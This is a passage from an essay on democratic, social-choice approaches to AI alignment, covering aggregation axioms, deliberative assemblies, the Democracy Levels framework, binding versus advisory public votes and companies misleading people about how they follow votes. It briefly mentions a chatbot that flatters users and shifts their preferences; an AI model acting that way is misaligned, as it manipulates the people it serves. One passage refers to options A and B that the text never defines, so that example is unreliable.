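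Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the preferences we collect are only information about what we care about. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit the systems' roles and that the people involved have negotiated. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling criticise two other targets, namely following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when a system deals with many parties, and that both have the wrong kind of justification. They propose treating people's claims fairly instead. On a view like this, the city could owe the blind person an accessible format whatever they put on their ballot.

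These arguments show that giving people what they voted for is not the same as treating them well. But they don't remove the need for an aggregation rule, because people also disagree about standards and claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that negotiations may fail, and suggest that AI systems could then follow norms that people *would* agree to. Someone has to work out what those norms are, and without a vote the public can't easily show that whoever did so got them wrong. Conitzer and colleagues similarly worry that someone could remove inconvenient feedback under the guise of correcting people's answers for psychological biases.

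Voters can use their ballots to say what they think is fair rather than what they selfishly or thoughtlessly want. Conitzer and colleagues point out that social choice theorists also study how to combine grades, probabilities and judgments about whether statements are true.

The flattery example is harder to address because standard axioms take each voter's preferences as given. A developer could survey people before and after they use the system and compare them with people who never use it. The comparison would show whether the system had changed what people want, but not whether the change was bad. People might also learn to like a chatbot that criticises their work, and many would be glad of the change.

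### Deliberation and reasons

Suppose 1,000 people answer a two-minute survey about an AI system, while another 1,000 spend four weekends questioning experts and each other before voting. If both groups cast the same ballots, every aggregation rule gives the same result for both, and the axioms provide no way to distinguish the two votes. Most of us would still trust the second vote more. Its participants had a chance to find mistakes in their own views, and they could give reasons for the decision to people who disagreed with it.

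In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) say it is essential to a democratic process that participants are well informed, that they can get beyond their first reactions to their deeper goals, and that outsiders can understand and check what happened. Most of their examples come from deliberative processes such as citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public study a question together and then decide. They cite the political theorist Hélène Landemore, among others, for the view that many people can reach better decisions than a few.

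Reasons can also affect what the result should be. Suppose three people are deciding whether a chatbot should refuse a certain kind of question. They agree that it should refuse only if the answer is both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere.

| Member | Is the answer dangerous? | Is it hard to find elsewhere? | Should the chatbot refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
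| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority thinks it holds, yet a majority votes against refusing. If the members voted only on whether to refuse, nobody would see that their decision contradicts their reasons.

However, social choice theory can represent this problem. Conitzer and colleagues mention it as a known danger of combining judgments naively. The panel could agree beforehand to vote on the two conditions and accept whatever follows from them, or to vote only on the conclusion. Discussion might change a member's mind, but if it doesn't, the panel still needs a rule, and axioms can help it choose one. The deliberative councils that Bachmann and colleagues suggest would debate first and then vote.

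Accountability is harder to express as an axiom, because it requires someone to answer for a decision and correct it if it was wrong. If the organisers publish the rule and the ballots, outsiders can check that the count followed the rule. They can't tell from this whether the organisers asked the right question or would change a bad decision.

### Votes that a company can ignore

The most serious objection is that a company can hold a perfect vote and then ignore the result. Ovadya and colleagues address this with their Democracy Levels framework. Inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, it rates how much power an organisation has handed over for a particular kind of decision.

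| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when the organisation asks for it |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, as long as it is feasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically, for example whenever a model is due for release |
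| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's public constitution exercise at level 1. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's text and decide whether to accept it, and level 3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result.

A separate scorecard covers 13 qualities of the process and its surroundings, including how well participants represent the public. Power and representation don't always go together. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on the company's platforms, has level 4 power over individual posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. The Board's power over general policy is level 1 because it can only advise.

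A process can also do well on the axioms but give the public little power, or the reverse. Suppose two companies each ask 100 people to set the maximum error rate for a hiring tool, and both groups have the same preferences.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 20 | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| 8 | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| 32 | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The first company takes the median, which is 3%. With single-peaked preferences like these, the median satisfies anonymity, participation, monotonicity, unanimity and strategy-proofness. But the company treats the result as advice and releases its tool with a limit of 5%, so its process is at level 1.

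The second company's charter requires a binding vote before every release, which puts it at level 4. The vote uses instant-runoff. The 3% limit has the fewest first-choice votes and is eliminated, and 1% then beats 5% by 60 to 40. The company has to adopt 1%, although 60 of the 100 people prefer 3% to 1%. The rule also violates the participation axiom, because six of the people who wanted 5% got their last choice by voting. If they had stayed at home, 5% would have been eliminated instead, and 3% would have beaten 1% by 54 to 40.

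The second company still serves its voters better than the first, since 60 of them prefer a limit of 1% to one of 5%. The distances between the limit and each voter's first choice add up to 216 percentage points at 5%, 184 at 1%, and 144 at 3%. In this case, a binding vote under a poor rule is better than a vote under a good rule whose result the company ignores, and a binding vote under the good rule would be better than either.

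Someone using only one of these standards would miss half of the problem. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to a poor process is risky, but none of their 13 qualities specifically concerns how the process combines ballots. The closest is robustness, which covers strategic behaviour. An assessor using these qualities could easily give the second company a high score without noticing that six people were worse off for having voted. An auditor who checked only the first company's voting rule would find nothing wrong.

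Unanimity would expose the problem if it were applied to the whole process, including what the company does after the vote, just as it exposes a system that ignores everyone. The first company fails this test if it would release its tool with a 5% limit even when all 100 people wanted 1%.

This is a good reply when a company always ignores the public, but not when it obeys only the votes it agrees with. Such a company could look obedient for years, until the public votes for something it opposes. To predict what it would do then, we have to know its legal obligations and who could enforce them. The scorecard is more useful here because it covers whether an organisation can bind itself technically and legally, and whether outside watchdogs are strong enough to hold it to its promises.

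A high level of democratic control can also apply to a trivial question. A company could hold binding votes on its chatbot's tone and make every other decision alone. Ovadya and colleagues deliberately take no position on which decisions should be democratic, but they think the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily avoid it, and when its effects are large enough to justify the resources a democratic process requires. A hiring tool seems to qualify, because job applicants can't choose which software an employer uses. Bachmann and colleagues go further and want public input at every stage of development, especially when the stakes are high.

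Even binding votes on important questions may not be enough. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025; the Baum who worked with Slavkovik) doubt that democratic methods alone can prevent AI systems from coercing people illegitimately. They suggest combining public input with expert judgement and safeguards against AI monopolies. Those safeguards matter for anyone who loses a vote, because a monopoly would leave them with no other system to use.

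### What defenders of the axioms claim

Defenders can accept most of these criticisms. Bachmann and colleagues say they don't mean to reduce democratic government to combining preferences, and they present their work as a complement to institutions and public participation. They also concede that a democratic process doesn't guarantee good outcomes for society. Conitzer and colleagues say that the legal and political questions need separate research.

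The case for the axioms is that reward learning already combines people's preferences, in what Conitzer and colleagues call a "rather intransparent or flawed" way. Once a company states the rule it uses to combine them, the public can argue about that rule.

Outsiders can also test a named rule without the company's permission. In the example above, a critic needs only 100 invented ballots to prove that the second company's rule can punish people for voting. It would be harder to prove that a discussion was shallow. This advantage over vaguer standards could also tempt companies to measure only what is easy to prove. A company could advertise that its survey satisfies five axioms and let people assume that the survey has power, when its democracy level would show that it has none.

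### Widening what an axiom can express

Some of the gaps exist because an axiom is usually a property of a rule. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) defines axioms more broadly. It treats a decision as the combination of a profile x, a rule f and an outcome y, and an axiom as any test that divides decisions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. These examples apply that definition to the hiring tool.

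| What the axiom depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| Profile | At least 500 people must take part |
| Rule | No voter can gain by lying |
| Outcome | The error limit must be below 5% |
| Profile and outcome | The limit must be the median of the voters' proposals |

A profile in this framework can contain any kind of information, so it could include a record of what participants read and discussed. "Every participant must hear from both sides" could then be an axiom.

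Suppose the voters' median is 3% and the company adopts 3%. An outsider can confirm from the ballots and the outcome that the limit matches the median. To tell whether the company is bound by the median, the outsider also needs to know what it would have done if the median had been 1%. A company that obeys every vote and one that obeys only when it agrees could both produce the same ballots and outcome. If the second company says it always follows the median, it commits what Abramowitz and Mattei call "counterfactual deception", because it misleads people about what would have happened if they had voted differently.

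Even an honest company can mislead people in this way. Suppose its policy is to use Copeland's rule when there is a Condorcet winner and the Borda count otherwise. When majority preferences form a cycle, the company picks the Borda winner and may tell voters that it used the Borda count. But on the earlier 60/40 profile it would have chosen A, whereas the Borda count chooses B, so it is really using a third rule that combines the two. Taken literally, the policy names two rules that the company never uses, so its decisions never comply with it. Abramowitz and Mattei call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. It doesn't arise for axioms that concern only the rule, or only the profile and the outcome, but it can arise when a policy combines several such axioms.

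Abramowitz and Mattei don't say which axioms are good, and they leave open how to translate people's demands from ordinary language into axioms. We could write "the company must obey every vote" as an axiom in their framework, but the company would still need a reason to comply, such as a contract or a law.
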